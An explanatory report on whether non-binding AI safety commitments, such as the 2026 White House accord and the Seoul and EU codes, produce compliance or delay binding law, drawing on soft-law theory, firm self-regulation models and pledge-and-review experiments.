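# Non-binding intermediate commitments in AI safety: do they produce compliance or postpone binding rules?

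## What an intermediate commitment is and how to tell whether it works

On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on the safety of the most capable AI models. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord carries no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Do promises like these change what companies and governments do? Do they bring binding rules closer, or give the signers a reason to put them off?

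Much of AI governance so far consists of such promises. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites Marchant and Gutierrez, who had examined more than 600 AI "soft law" programmes by 2023. Soft law means standards, certificates, codes and principles that nobody can enforce as law. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) read the primary texts of jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found are in binding law.

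A non-binding commitment is a public or written promise that creates no legal duty and carries no legal penalty of its own. An intermediate commitment is a non-binding commitment offered to a state or firm that has not accepted, or does not yet face, the full binding obligation. A separate law may still bind the same firm, whether or not it signs the commitment.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

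"Binding" and "non-binding" make a crude pair. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, split the difference between law and mere understanding into three dimensions, each a matter of degree:

- **Obligation:** how far a rule legally binds the parties, so that others can judge their conduct by the procedures and arguments of law.
- **Precision:** how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids.
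- **Delegation:** how much authority the parties give to outsiders to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes.

The dimensions can vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is moderately precise but has no legal force, since its parties specified that nobody could register it with the United Nations as a treaty. Some treaties are soft too, such as the 1994 climate convention, which obliges its parties to act only after considering their own national priorities and circumstances.

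None of this measures how demanding a rule is or whether anyone obeys it. Abbott and colleagues point out that a declaration without legal force can have the same content as a treaty. A more precise rule is also not always stricter. Drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour may slow down more for "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55.

A political pledge such as the White House accord creates no legal obligation and involves almost no delegation, since the outside auditor can report a problem but cannot legally compel a repair. Its terms can still become more precise, which makes it easier to check but no more binding. For example, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on 3 December 2026 officials and the companies set dates for parts of the accord: an auditor by the end of December and minimum standards for internal controls by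 the end of January 2027.

When a voluntary code is attached to a law, the obligation comes from the law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is optional, but the EU AI Act imposes duties on developers whether or not they sign it. The code supplies detail for those duties. International lawyers call this "elaborative soft law", a term that Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, take from the legal scholar Christine Chinkin.

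Under a testing agreement, a developer lets a government body examine a model. In the United States, that body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The developer delegates some fact-finding, but usually not the decision about how to respond to the findings. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its findings. However, a body with a weak formal mandate can go beyond it in practice. The High Commissioner on National Minorities, a European post, had only the formal task of preventing conflict, but also pressed states to respect legal and non-legal norms.

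Partner status is harder to classify. It is a recognised relation to an organisation or regime that carries some, but not all, of the benefits and duties of membership. The rules may bind members fully but require little of a partner, so obligation has to be judged by what the partner owes. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention shows how outsiders' roles can differ. Eleven non-member states took part in negotiating it, while Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee only in 2025, after the negotiators had adopted the text. They joined as observers, a status that lets them attend meetings but gives them no duties under the treaty.

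### A step towards law, or a substitute for it

Supporters see a non-binding commitment as a first step toward binding rules. The Biden administration presented the first American company pledges this way when the White House (2023) wrote that it was working with leading companies "to take steps now" while it moved urgently on regulation. Abbott and colleagues argue that declarations without legal force can shape what states do and what they expect of one another, and that a party that has accepted a non-binding version finds it harder to object to a binding one. A non-binding text is also easier to negotiate. It lets doubtful parties learn before they bind themselves, and they may promise more if they need not fear a court. In AI, Schwab and colleagues report a practitioner's forecast of "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments develop into shared assessments and then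 into market expectations that work much like regulation.

Some regimes have hardened. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was aspirational, and a binding covenant later spelled out the civil and political rights it had sketched. The ozone regime went from a vague convention in 1985 to the precise Montreal Protocol two years later, but the convention was already a treaty, so it is weaker evidence that non-binding commitments lead to binding rules. Other regimes did not harden. The rules on whaling kept about the same legal character for decades, and exchange rates became less regulated by law when they moved from fixed to floating. Abbott and colleagues decline to say which direction is normal. That seems right, because a list of soft texts that later became law doesn't show how many did not.

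Critics claim that non-binding commitments forestall binding law, which means they make it less likely, later or weaker. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, grant that soft law gives legislators a vocabulary and courts some evidence of due care, but add that it also provides a venue where "a state that will not legislate can appear to govern". Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that, hours before the accord, President Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that AI laboratories write their own commitments, choose the criteria for judging them and revise them alone, while competition rewards whichever laboratory loosens its commitments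 first. The same paper concedes that these laboratories have invested more in safety than any law required. Supporters can take that as evidence that pledges work, but critics can answer that the companies would have spent the money anyway.

Both claims may hold, under different conditions. Shaffer and Pollack expect soft and hard law to build on each other where powerful states want roughly the same thing. Where those states disagree over who will bear the burden, Shaffer and Pollack expect governments to promote soft law to weaken hard law. Their example is the long dispute between the United States and Europe over genetically modified food. The argument needs adapting for AI because, in their account, soft law undermines an existing treaty, whereas the complaint about AI pledges mostly concerns statutes that no legislature has passed.

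### Three tests

To decide between the two claims one has to ask three things of any commitment.

1. Did conduct match the promise?
2. Did the promise cause the conduct?
3. Did binding rules come sooner or later because of it?

The first test is for compliance, which means conduct that matches what a party promised, whatever the reason. Shaffer and Pollack borrow the distinction between compliance and effectiveness from the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, who reserves "effectiveness" for cases in which a rule actually led to the behaviour. Vague promises pass the first test easily, and some are so general that nobody could say what would breach them. A party can also do exactly what it promised and leave much of the danger unaddressed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while they share the risk of a catastrophe.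 The White House accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race, though its audits could still lower the risk by other means.

Most of the difficulty is in the second test. Suppose two firms each release ten models a year. Firm A has tested every model before release for years, and Firm B tests none. A government invites both to pledge that they will test. A signs because it already does what the pledge asks, and B declines. A year later, A has tested ten models and B none. A comparison of signers with non-signers would show a gap of ten tested models, but the pledge caused none of it. This is the selection effect, the difference between signers and non-signers that existed before signing and so cannot be the result of it.

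Now let B sign as well and test four of its ten models. B has broken its promise six times and will finish far below A on any scorecard, yet all of the change since the pledge happened at B. Even those four may be too generous. If a third firm, C, refused to sign and still went from none to three because customers had begun to ask for test results, the pledge deserves credit for about one model:

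(4 − 0) − (3 − 0) = 1

The subtraction assumes that B and C would have changed in the same way without the commitment. That is a strong assumption, because B chose to sign and C declined. The comparison is even harder in frontier AI, where there are only a handful of developers and many of them sign the same pledges, so there is often no non-signer like C.

The third test compares what the legislature did with what it would have done without the pledge, which nobody can observe. Timing can mislead, because firms have most reason to volunteer when the regulatory threat is high, that is, when they think a binding law will follow if voluntary action fails. A pledge may therefore appear shortly before a statute without having helped it along, and the statute might have come earlier or been stricter if the firms had offered nothing. If no law follows, the pledge may have stopped it, or it may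 never have had enough votes to pass. Telling these possibilities apart takes evidence from inside the process, such as a bill that changed after the pledge or a legislator who cited the pledge as a reason to wait.

The same promise can also pass one test and fail another. A pledge might improve conduct at every firm that signs it, and lawmakers might respond to that improvement by dropping a bill that would have covered the firms that didn't sign.

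### The main AI commitments since 2023

Two things besides the promise itself may influence a signer. One is an access incentive, meaning a market, contract, technology or permission to release a product that a participant gains by taking part or loses by staying out. The other is a binding rule in the background. The table lists both for each commitment. The access column excludes reputation and goodwill, and "none" there means that the commitment's text attached no access benefit.

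This section follows Darapaneni and colleagues on the summits and the G7 code. The Chinese industry pledge appears in the bibliography of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports on the White House meeting of August 2026. This section leaves out the Council of Europe convention because it is a treaty, although it binds only the states that ratify it.

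| Date | Commitment | Who signed or took part | Access incentive | Binding rule behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July and September 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven AI companies, then eight more | None | Executive order of October 2023; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | G7 states and the EU; companies have been able to report on their own conduct since February 2025 | None | None |
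| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 states and the EU | None | None |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Sixteen companies at first | None | None |
| From August 2024 | Testing agreements with the US body now called CAISI | Anthropic and OpenAI first | None | None |
| 2024 | AI Safety Commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance | Chinese AI companies | None | None for the pledge itself; China has separate filing and labelling rules |
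| February 2025 | Paris summit declaration | Participating states; the US and the UK declined | None | None |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that chose to sign; Meta declined | A recognised way to show compliance in the EU market | EU AI Act |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | More than eighty states and organisations, including the US and China | None | None |
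| August 2026 | White House rules for frontier models, kept private | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others attended the meeting | Release of new models, in practice | None made public |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | None | None; the text leaves later legislation open |

In most of these rows, a company or state lost nothing tangible by not signing. Good conduct by the signers is therefore easier to attribute to the promise, if one can rule out selection (the possibility that they would have behaved well anyway). The EU code and the American release reviews of 2026, by contrast, give developers a solid reason to comply, so good conduct under them is poor evidence that a promise alone would have had the same effect.

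## Formal models: why an unenforceable promise might be kept, or used to avoid a law

A party that would gain by breaking an unenforceable promise needs some other reason to keep it. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have proposed several, mostly while studying treaties, tariffs and pollution. Their models prove nothing about AI companies, but they are useful because they make different predictions, especially about what happens to a signer's effort once a law is no longer a threat.

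### Why states choose a text without legal force

States routinely negotiate agreements and then specify that they are not legally enforceable, which would be odd in a supply contract that two large companies had spent months negotiating. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, find this puzzling because the enforcement of international law is already so weak that one would expect states to take every chance to strengthen it. They use "soft law" to mean texts that are not binding, rather than in Abbott and Snidal's wider sense, which also includes vague treaties.

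Some agreements need no enforcement. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control harmonises how 27 states inspect ships, and once they have settled on a procedure, none has much to gain by departing from it. Either a binding or a non-binding text can set such a rule, but a non-binding one has the small advantage that lower-ranking officials can conclude it without the approvals a treaty needs. A shared format for reporting AI incidents might work the same way, but a promise to hold back a profitable model would not, because the signer has a continuing incentive to break it.

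For the harder cases, Guzman and Meyer start from what happens after a breach. A company that breaks a contract pays damages, so the other side gains what the company loses. A state that breaks a treaty seldom pays anybody. It loses some of its reputation, which makes its next promise less valuable, and other states may retaliate in ways that also hurt themselves. If Russia broke an arms treaty with the United States, Russia's standing would suffer everywhere, but the United States would not gain the standing Russia lost. For states deciding what to sign, the prospect of such penalties is therefore useful only if it deters a breach, because penalties imposed after a breach are pure waste. A treaty carries larger penalties than a non-binding agreement, so it deters more breaches but wastes more on those that happen anyway.

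States should therefore choose soft law when the extra loss they expect from violations exceeds the value of the violations that a treaty would have deterred. Guzman and Meyer give this condition in words, but it is easy to write down. In some circumstances the parties would comply with either kind of text, and these make no difference. Let b be the chance of circumstances in which they would keep a treaty but violate a soft text, and c the chance of circumstances in which they would violate both. Let V be the joint value of compliance, and let H and S be the joint losses that follow a violation of hard and of soft law. Soft law is then the better choice if

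c(H − S) > b(V + S)

The left side is the extra waste under a treaty, and the right side is what a treaty saves by deterring a breach, which is the value of compliance plus the avoided soft penalty. Take V = 100, H = 80, S = 10 and b = 0.1. If c is 0.2, the left side is 14 and the right side is 11, so the states should choose soft law. If c is 0.1, the left side falls to 7 and they should sign a treaty.

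This theory complicates comparisons of compliance under soft law and treaties. Under this theory, states use soft law where they expect breaches that no treaty would stop, so soft law could have the worse record even if making it binding would have changed very little. The theory also does little to explain company pledges. A fine only transfers money from a company to the treasury, so a government that only wants to avoid waste has no strong reason to prefer a pledge to a law with fines.

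States may also want rules they can change. Most treaties need unanimous consent for an amendment, so one state can block a change that nearly all the others want. Breaking a soft rule has milder consequences, so a state with a strong interest can announce a new reading of it and see whether the others follow. Guzman and Meyer's example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 45 states that publish non-binding export guidelines. The guidelines ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India, whose 1974 nuclear test had prompted the group's creation. In 2005 and 2006 the United States negotiated a deal for such trade on its own. Congress changed American law to permit the trade in December 2006, and the group allowed it in September 2008.

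Guzman and Meyer expect states to leave room for changing a rule by openly breaking it when they are unsure that today's rule will suit future conditions, doubt that they could renegotiate it, and can count on one state or a small group to lead. Frontier AI meets at least the first two conditions. The same leeway also means that ordinary cheating has milder consequences. A cheating state hides its breach because it hopes the others will keep complying, whereas a state that wants a new rule has to break the old one in public.

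The same distinction could help in assessing AI companies that rewrite their own safety rules, though it doesn't settle much. Guzman and Meyer note that the other parties may accept a change that leaves them worse off if the leader can credibly refuse to return to the old rule. A company that openly loosens a safety threshold may be fixing a bad rule, or it may be pulling its rivals down to a lower standard.

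### How much did the promise ask?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, tell a story about a school board member who favours cuts to music budgets. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras rehearse 75 percent less than they used to, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. She counts the mistakes, finds equally few in both places, and concludes that rehearsals do no good. She overlooks the possibility that her own orchestras have switched to easier pieces.

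States choose which treaties to join, so a good record of compliance may only show that they chose easy ones. The record doesn't measure depth, which Downs and colleagues define as the extent to which an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A pledge to test every model before release has no depth for a firm that already does so. Even perfect compliance can be useless. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, mention that the whale population crashed because the whaling convention's quotas were too high, although members kept fully to them.

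Downs and colleagues use a model of tariffs to show why deeper promises need stronger enforcement. Two states trade, and each would like the other to cut tariffs while it keeps its own. Without a treaty, both set tariffs of 100 percent. Under a treaty, each knows that if it cheats, the other will go back to high tariffs for some number of periods. As the promised cut deepens, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. If the states discount the future at about 5 percent a period, a tariff cut of 5 percent needs two periods of punishment, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent. The exact limit depends on the equations chosen for the example.

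None of this requires a binding text, because the punishment is the other side's own return to high tariffs. Guzman and Meyer agree that such reciprocity works as well for a pledge as for a treaty. It works best between two parties, because in a large group few members will abandon a deal that suits them to punish one small member for cheating.

Downs and colleagues then looked for deep agreements without enforcement and found few. They cite James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that the Montreal Protocol codified cuts in ozone-destroying gases that polluters were already prepared to make. Trade rules did become more demanding, but governments strengthened the penalties at the same time. The old trade regime had used sanctions only once, while its successor, the World Trade Organization, authorises retaliation automatically unless the offender withdraws the measure or provides compensation.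 The nuclear arms cuts at the end of the Cold War fit this pattern less well, because they look deep but had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system, whose conduct would be the baseline for judging how deep the cuts were, no longer existed.

Their target was the "managerial school", scholars who treat non-compliance more as a problem to solve than an offence to punish. Chayes and Chayes had set out much of its case three years earlier. They think nobody can measure the general rate of compliance, and they adopt the working assumption that states tend to comply. Officials follow an established rule partly because weighing each decision afresh takes a lot of work, and partly because they shaped the rule to suit their state when they negotiated it. When states fall short, the usual reasons are a vague text, a lack of money or skill, or the time it takes to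 comply. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported, as required, how much they consumed of the gases it controls. Most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help.

Part of this also applies to company pledges. A company that has hired a testing team and written procedures for it will probably keep testing out of routine. But Chayes and Chayes also rely on the sense of duty that comes with law, and a pledge carries less of it.

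Chayes and Chayes also answered the charge of shallowness by arguing that agreements often start with low requirements on purpose. After the vague ozone convention of 1985, the Montreal Protocol required a 50 percent cut in the main gases, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out altogether. It is hard to say what drove this sequence because, as they point out, scientists came to agree on the damage from these gases in the same years. The convention may have helped governments act on the science, or governments might have made the same cuts without it.

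Oil pollution from tankers is a more helpful case, and both schools claim it. From 1954 to 1978 governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. Then they required separate tanks for ballast water, and nearly every owner who had to install them did so, although the tanks cost money and took up cargo space. Managerialists credit transparency, since an inspector in port can see a tank but not what the ship discharged in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues add that port authorities could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and that a day's detention cost its operator some $20,000. The tanker rules were binding, so the case doesn't show whether promises are kept, but it suggests that an access incentive (here, entry to port) can get companies to meet an expensive requirement if someone can check whether they have met it.

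### Firms that expect a law

Most models of company pledges start from the fact that a company cannot refuse a statute the way a state can refuse a treaty. A firm that does not make a voluntary commitment risks having a law imposed on it.

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a polluter that joins a voluntary agreement because it faces a threat of legislation. Both sides can gain, since a firm that chooses its own method can cut pollution more cheaply than it could under a statute. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, examined whether the public gains. In their model, a regulator and a firm bargain over the size of the cut, and if they fail to agree, the legislature imposes one with a known probability.

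A voluntary agreement may leave the environment better or worse off than legislation would, depending on how likely the law is, which side has more bargaining power, and what it costs society to raise money for subsidies. If the law is nearly certain and the regulator is in a strong position, the firm will accept at least as large a cut in pollution as the law would have required, because the agreement lets it make the cut more cheaply. If the law is unlikely and the firm has more bargaining power, the regulator settles for a small cut, because the alternative is probably no cut at all. Voluntary agreements therefore benefit the public most when the government could have passed the law anyway.

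An industry of many firms also has a free-rider problem, because each firm would rather the others did the work. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson 2000) models a regulator that sets one emissions target for a whole industry and threatens a tax if the industry misses it. Some firms still have reason to join the agreement, because they would rather carry the burden of meeting the target than pay the tax, while the firms that stay out avoid both. The target covers total emissions, so members can make up for the outsiders by cutting more. The result would not apply to a danger that one careless developer could cause alone.

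In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), firms face the threat that consumers will campaign for a law. If firms do enough voluntarily, the extra benefit of a law no longer covers the cost of a campaign, and consumers don't start one. Suppose a law would be worth 60 to consumers and a campaign would cost them 45. If firms voluntarily give them slightly more than 15, a law would add less than 45, so consumers don't campaign.

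The firms have forestalled a stricter law, yet the consumers are no worse off, because they get about 15, which is what they would have had left after paying for the campaign. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which self-regulation leaves everyone at least as well off, once the cost of influencing policy is counted. But the example covers only the people who would have paid for the campaign. Anyone the law would have protected at no cost to themselves is worse off. Maxwell and colleagues also tested part of the argument on releases of toxic chemicals. Using rising membership of conservation groups as a sign of regulatory threat, they found that a greater threat led firms to cut their releases. This is evidence that threats lead firms to make an effort, but it doesn't show that the effort prevented any laws.

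Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* adds activists who can boycott a firm, though boycotting hurts them too, and models the conflict over time. Without a regulator, having the option to regulate itself is bad for the firm, because activists have more reason to boycott a firm that can give in. With a regulator, the option is good for the firm, which regulates itself to forestall a public rule, while activists boycott to make that rule more likely. The same pledge could thus be a victory for campaigners in a country where legislation is out of the question, but a defeat where it is close. Harstad's separate model of pledge-and-review bargaining, discussed with the experiments in the next section, has each party propose its own contribution. All parties must accept the pledges, and a rejection delays the agreement.

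A government may offer firms publicity and modest technical help through a voluntary agreement because political opposition has made a tax impossible. Lyon (2000) makes this argument in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, objecting to earlier work that treats such agreements as a cheap and superior way to avoid clumsy regulation. On Lyon's account, a weak agreement results from the absence of a law and did not cause it.

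### A worked example

The models of firms mostly concern the decision to make a voluntary commitment. Keeping that commitment later is a separate decision, and an example with round numbers shows how much the two can differ.

Suppose a law would cost a firm 100 and has a 0.4 chance of passing. The expected cost is 40, so the firm would be willing to spend up to 40 on voluntary effort if pledging it would remove the threat of the law.

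After the firm has signed, legislators move on to other matters. If the firm breaks its promise, the chance that they revive the law and pass it is only 0.1. Breaking the promise has an expected cost of 10, so the firm will keep it only if the effort costs 10 or less. A firm that promised effort costing 40 and then did nothing would face an expected cost of 10, down from 40 before it signed.

An access incentive can raise the cost of a breach. If a firm that breaches its promise has a 0.6 chance of losing entry to a market worth 50, the expected cost of a breach rises by 30, and a promise that costs up to 40 to keep is worth keeping again.

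| Decision | Calculation | Most effort worth making |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, to remove the threat of a law | 0.4 × 100 | 40 |
| Keep the promise, no access incentive | 0.1 × 100 | 10 |
| Keep the promise, with an access incentive | 0.1 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 | 40 |

Access also makes signing more attractive, and by a larger amount. If the firm gains the full 50 by signing, it should be willing to promise effort costing up to 90, although it will still keep its promise only up to a cost of 40. A scheme that gives firms benefits when they sign and seldom withdraws them will attract firms that don't intend to do much.

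The fall from 40 to 10 results only from the fall in the chance of a law from 0.4 to 0.1. If a breach restored the original threat in full, that threat alone would make the firm keep its whole promise. If the breach caused a scandal and raised the chance to 0.6, effort costing up to 60 would be worth keeping. The threat after a breach could arguably be weaker or stronger than the original. Bills lose their sponsors and breaches of vague promises are hard to catch, but a broken public promise also gives campaigners a new argument. The 40 also depends on how much the pledge reduces the threat. If the pledge only halved it, to 0.2, the firm would offer no more than 20.

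In the example, the firm can also stop paying whenever it likes. By contrast, an owner who has welded ballast tanks into a ship has already spent the money and has little to gain by reversing the change. Safety testing is closer to the example, because the firm has to decide again with every model whether to spend the staff time and computing power.

The legislators in the example take the promise at face value. If they had done the same calculation, they would have seen that a promise of 40 was unlikely to be kept, and they would have dropped the bill only for a promise of 10 or less, or because they wanted an excuse. A firm can forestall a law with a promise it won't keep only if the legislature is credulous or not very keen on the law.

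Finally, the model assumes that the firm cares only about the law and the market. The 10 would be higher if the firm had staff who would resign over a breach, customers who would leave, or routines that would carry on regardless.

### What the models predict

The table applies the models to the main types of commitment. Several rows extend the models to cases they were not designed for.

| Type of commitment | Conduct to expect | Effect on binding rules to expect |
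|---|---|---|
| Shared format or procedure | Compliance without penalties, since nobody gains by deviating | Little, because a binding version would add little |
| Declaration by states, no access incentive | High compliance with shallow terms; vagueness or breaches where the terms are deep | Deeper rules later if interests or evidence change |
| Company pledge while a law is likely | Real effort at first, which fades as the threat recedes | A later or weaker law |
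| Company pledge with no law in prospect | Effort that rises and falls with pressure from customers and activists | None, since there is no law to forestall |
| Testing agreement with a government body | Cooperation while tests are cheap; reluctance to act on costly findings | The same as for a company pledge, depending on the threat |
| Partner status | Many join for the benefits; reforms last while the organisation can withdraw them | Full membership only if it brings something that partners lack |
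| Voluntary code with a law behind it | Effort that rises with the chance of enforcement | Pressure to delay or weaken the existing law |
| Review tied to permission to release a model | Compliance even with costly terms, while a refusal would block the release | Less demand for a statute if the reviews appear to work |

The formal models behind these predictions hold the parties' interests fixed. Shaffer and Pollack describe a rival, constructivist school, which holds that states' interests form partly through their dealings with one another. Chayes and Chayes also think negotiators sometimes discover their interests while negotiating. If this is true of AI, we would expect some signers to maintain or increase their effort even after the threat of a law has gone and with no access at stake, which a firm in the worked example has no reason to do.

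## Experiments: what people do with non-binding pledges

Experimenters can remove the selection effect by deciding at random who gets to make a pledge, which governments almost never do. But the participants are mostly students playing for small sums of money.

Most of these experiments use some version of a public goods game. Each player can keep some money or put it into a common fund that benefits everyone. A player earns most by keeping the money, but all players earn more if everybody contributes than if nobody does. Economists have added pledges to such games largely to imitate the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, which relies on pledge and review. Each party sets its own target and the others assess it, with no penalty for missing it. AI companies do something similar when they publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will test their most capable models and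 what they will do if a model proves dangerous.

### Players who grade one another

In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) put 195 students in Magdeburg into groups of five. Each player had five black chips worth 10 cents each and fifteen red chips worth €1 each. Every chip contributed, of either colour, paid each group member 5 cents. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every member lost €20. Above 50, the risk of this "catastrophe" fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. The group had only 25 black chips, so it could not reduce the risk without contributing red ones.

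Past the threshold, one more red chip lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, which is worth 40 cents to each player, on top of the 5 cents. The contributor gives up €1 to gain 45 cents, while the group gains €2.25. Each player would get €24 if everyone contributed everything and €14.50 if everyone contributed nothing.

Before contributing, each player proposed a group target, and the median proposal became the target. Each player then pledged an amount. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. The players contributed in two stages and saw one another's choices after each stage. In three of the four treatments, they also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), but the grades did not affect anyone's pay.

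| When players graded one another | Mean proposal for the target | Mean grade received | Median group contribution | Range of group contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 79 | – | About 60 | 35–78 |
| After the pledges | 92 | 2.1 | About 60 | 54–85 |
| Between the two contributions | 85 | 3.3 | About 60 | 30–92 |
| After the last contribution | 92 | 3.6 | Above 70 | 25–95 |

In every treatment, groups on average pledged less than their target and contributed less than they pledged. Across all 39 groups, the target averaged about 91 chips and the members' combined pledges averaged about 85. Mean contributions ranged from about 58 chips without grading to about 69 when the grading came last.

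Grading after the pledges or at the end clearly raised the targets, and all three kinds of grading raised pledges at least somewhat. The evidence that grading raised contributions is weak. Contributions rose from 58 to 69, which cut the average risk of catastrophe from 84 to 62 percent. That reduction would be valuable, but with only ten groups in each of the two treatments compared, the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

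Grading affected contributions indirectly. It raised the target, a higher target went with higher pledges, and higher pledges led players to expect more from the others. Players who expected more then contributed more. The effect was weaker because high pledges didn't reliably predict high contributions. Players who pledged little almost always gave little, but those who pledged a lot only sometimes gave a lot. If AI companies are similar, a weak safety framework is a good guide to what a company will do, but a strong one is much less reliable.

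The graders seem to have noticed this too. When they could see only pledges, they gave better grades for higher ones. At the end, when they could compare pledges with contributions, they gave worse grades for higher pledges when the contribution was the same.

A few free riders greatly reduced their groups' contributions. In the six groups that contributed 50 chips or fewer, an average of 1.66 members had put in five chips or fewer in the first stage, compared with 0.09 in the eleven groups that reached 75. Their fellow group members saw this and cut their contributions in the second stage.

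### Pledges that take effect only if everyone approves

The economist Bård Harstad has modelled a stricter version of pledge and review, which works as follows:

1. Each party proposes its own contribution, without knowing what the others will propose.
2. Everyone sees all the pledges and accepts or rejects them as a set.
3. If everyone accepts, the pledges take effect.
4. If anyone rejects them, the parties start again after a delay, which costs them all something.

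Harstad's model predicts that pledging achieves nothing if each party knows how much a delay would hurt the others. Each can trim its pledge a little, confident that the others would rather accept than wait, until nobody promises more than they would have done anyway. A party that is unsure how patient the others are pledges more, because a patient partner might wait rather than accept a trimmed pledge.

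In *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, Lippert and Tremewan (2021) tested a simplified version of Harstad's model on 310 participants in Auckland. Participants played 20 rounds in pairs, changing partners each round. Each player had 12 units per round, and every unit contributed paid both players 0.75. If either player rejected the pledges, the round ended and each received a fallback payment, which replaced the delay in Harstad's model. The fallback was 12 for everyone in one treatment. In two others it was set at random to 6 or 18, and players learned the amounts before pledging in one treatment and only afterwards in the other. A high fallback represents a patient party, because a player with one loses less from a rejection.

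| Treatment | Predicted mean pledge | Actual mean pledge | Pairs that agreed | Mean contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledges or vote | – | – | – | 2.6 |
| Fallback of 12 | 0–2 | 7.6 | 70% | 5.5 |
| Fallback of 6 or 18, known before pledging | 2–5.5 | 5.7 | 53% | 3.5 |
| Fallback of 6 or 18, unknown when pledging | 12 | 6.2 | 46% | 3.3 |

The theory predicted that uncertainty would produce the highest pledges, but contributions were highest without it. All three forms of the procedure still raised average payoffs by about 10 percent over the game without a vote. With the fixed fallback, contributions also held up for all 20 rounds, whereas they declined in the ordinary game.

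Lippert and Tremewan think the vote works because many people will cooperate if their partner does, and being able to refuse protects them if their partner doesn't. Suppose one player offers all 12 units and the other offers none. In the ordinary game, the generous player gets 9 and the other gets 21. With a vote and a fixed fallback, the generous player can refuse, and both get 12. An uncertain fallback worked less well, partly because it made players kinder. Some whose fallback turned out to be 18 accepted poor offers even though they would have earned more by refusing, which weakened the incentive to make good offers.

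In this experiment, the software carried out the pledges once both players approved them, so nobody could break a promise. The result is therefore evidence about negotiation and provides little evidence about compliance. An AI company that offered to delay a model if its rivals delayed theirs would be in a similar position only if somebody could enforce the deal on all of them.

### High compliance and no effect

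Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, let people break their pledges and varied the consequences. They recruited 371 participants in Singapore, who played online in groups of three for 18 rounds. In each round a player chose to produce between 0 and 40 units and earned 12 for each, unless a disaster wiped out that player's earnings for the round. The risk of disaster depended on what all three produced:

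risk = (total production / 100)²

If each produces 20, the total is 60 and the risk is 36 percent. Purely selfish players should produce 25.8 each, with a risk of 60 percent. The group would do best at 19.2 each, with a risk of 33 percent.

The first three rounds were the same for everyone. After that, some groups could make three-round agreements. Each member proposed a ceiling on their own production, the group voted by majority, and each member then chose whether to join. In some of these groups, a member who joined and then exceeded the ceiling paid 8 for every unit above it. Three of the six treatments also had peer evaluation, in which players awarded one another reputation points. The player with the most points at the end had a tree planted in their name.

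| Treatment | Mean production | Mean pledge | Joined | Pledged less than they first produced | Kept the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 23.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Evaluation only | 23.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 25.4 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges and evaluation | 23.5 | 25.7 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges and penalties | 24.0 | 26.3 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
| Pledges, penalties and evaluation | 23.6 | 26.0 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

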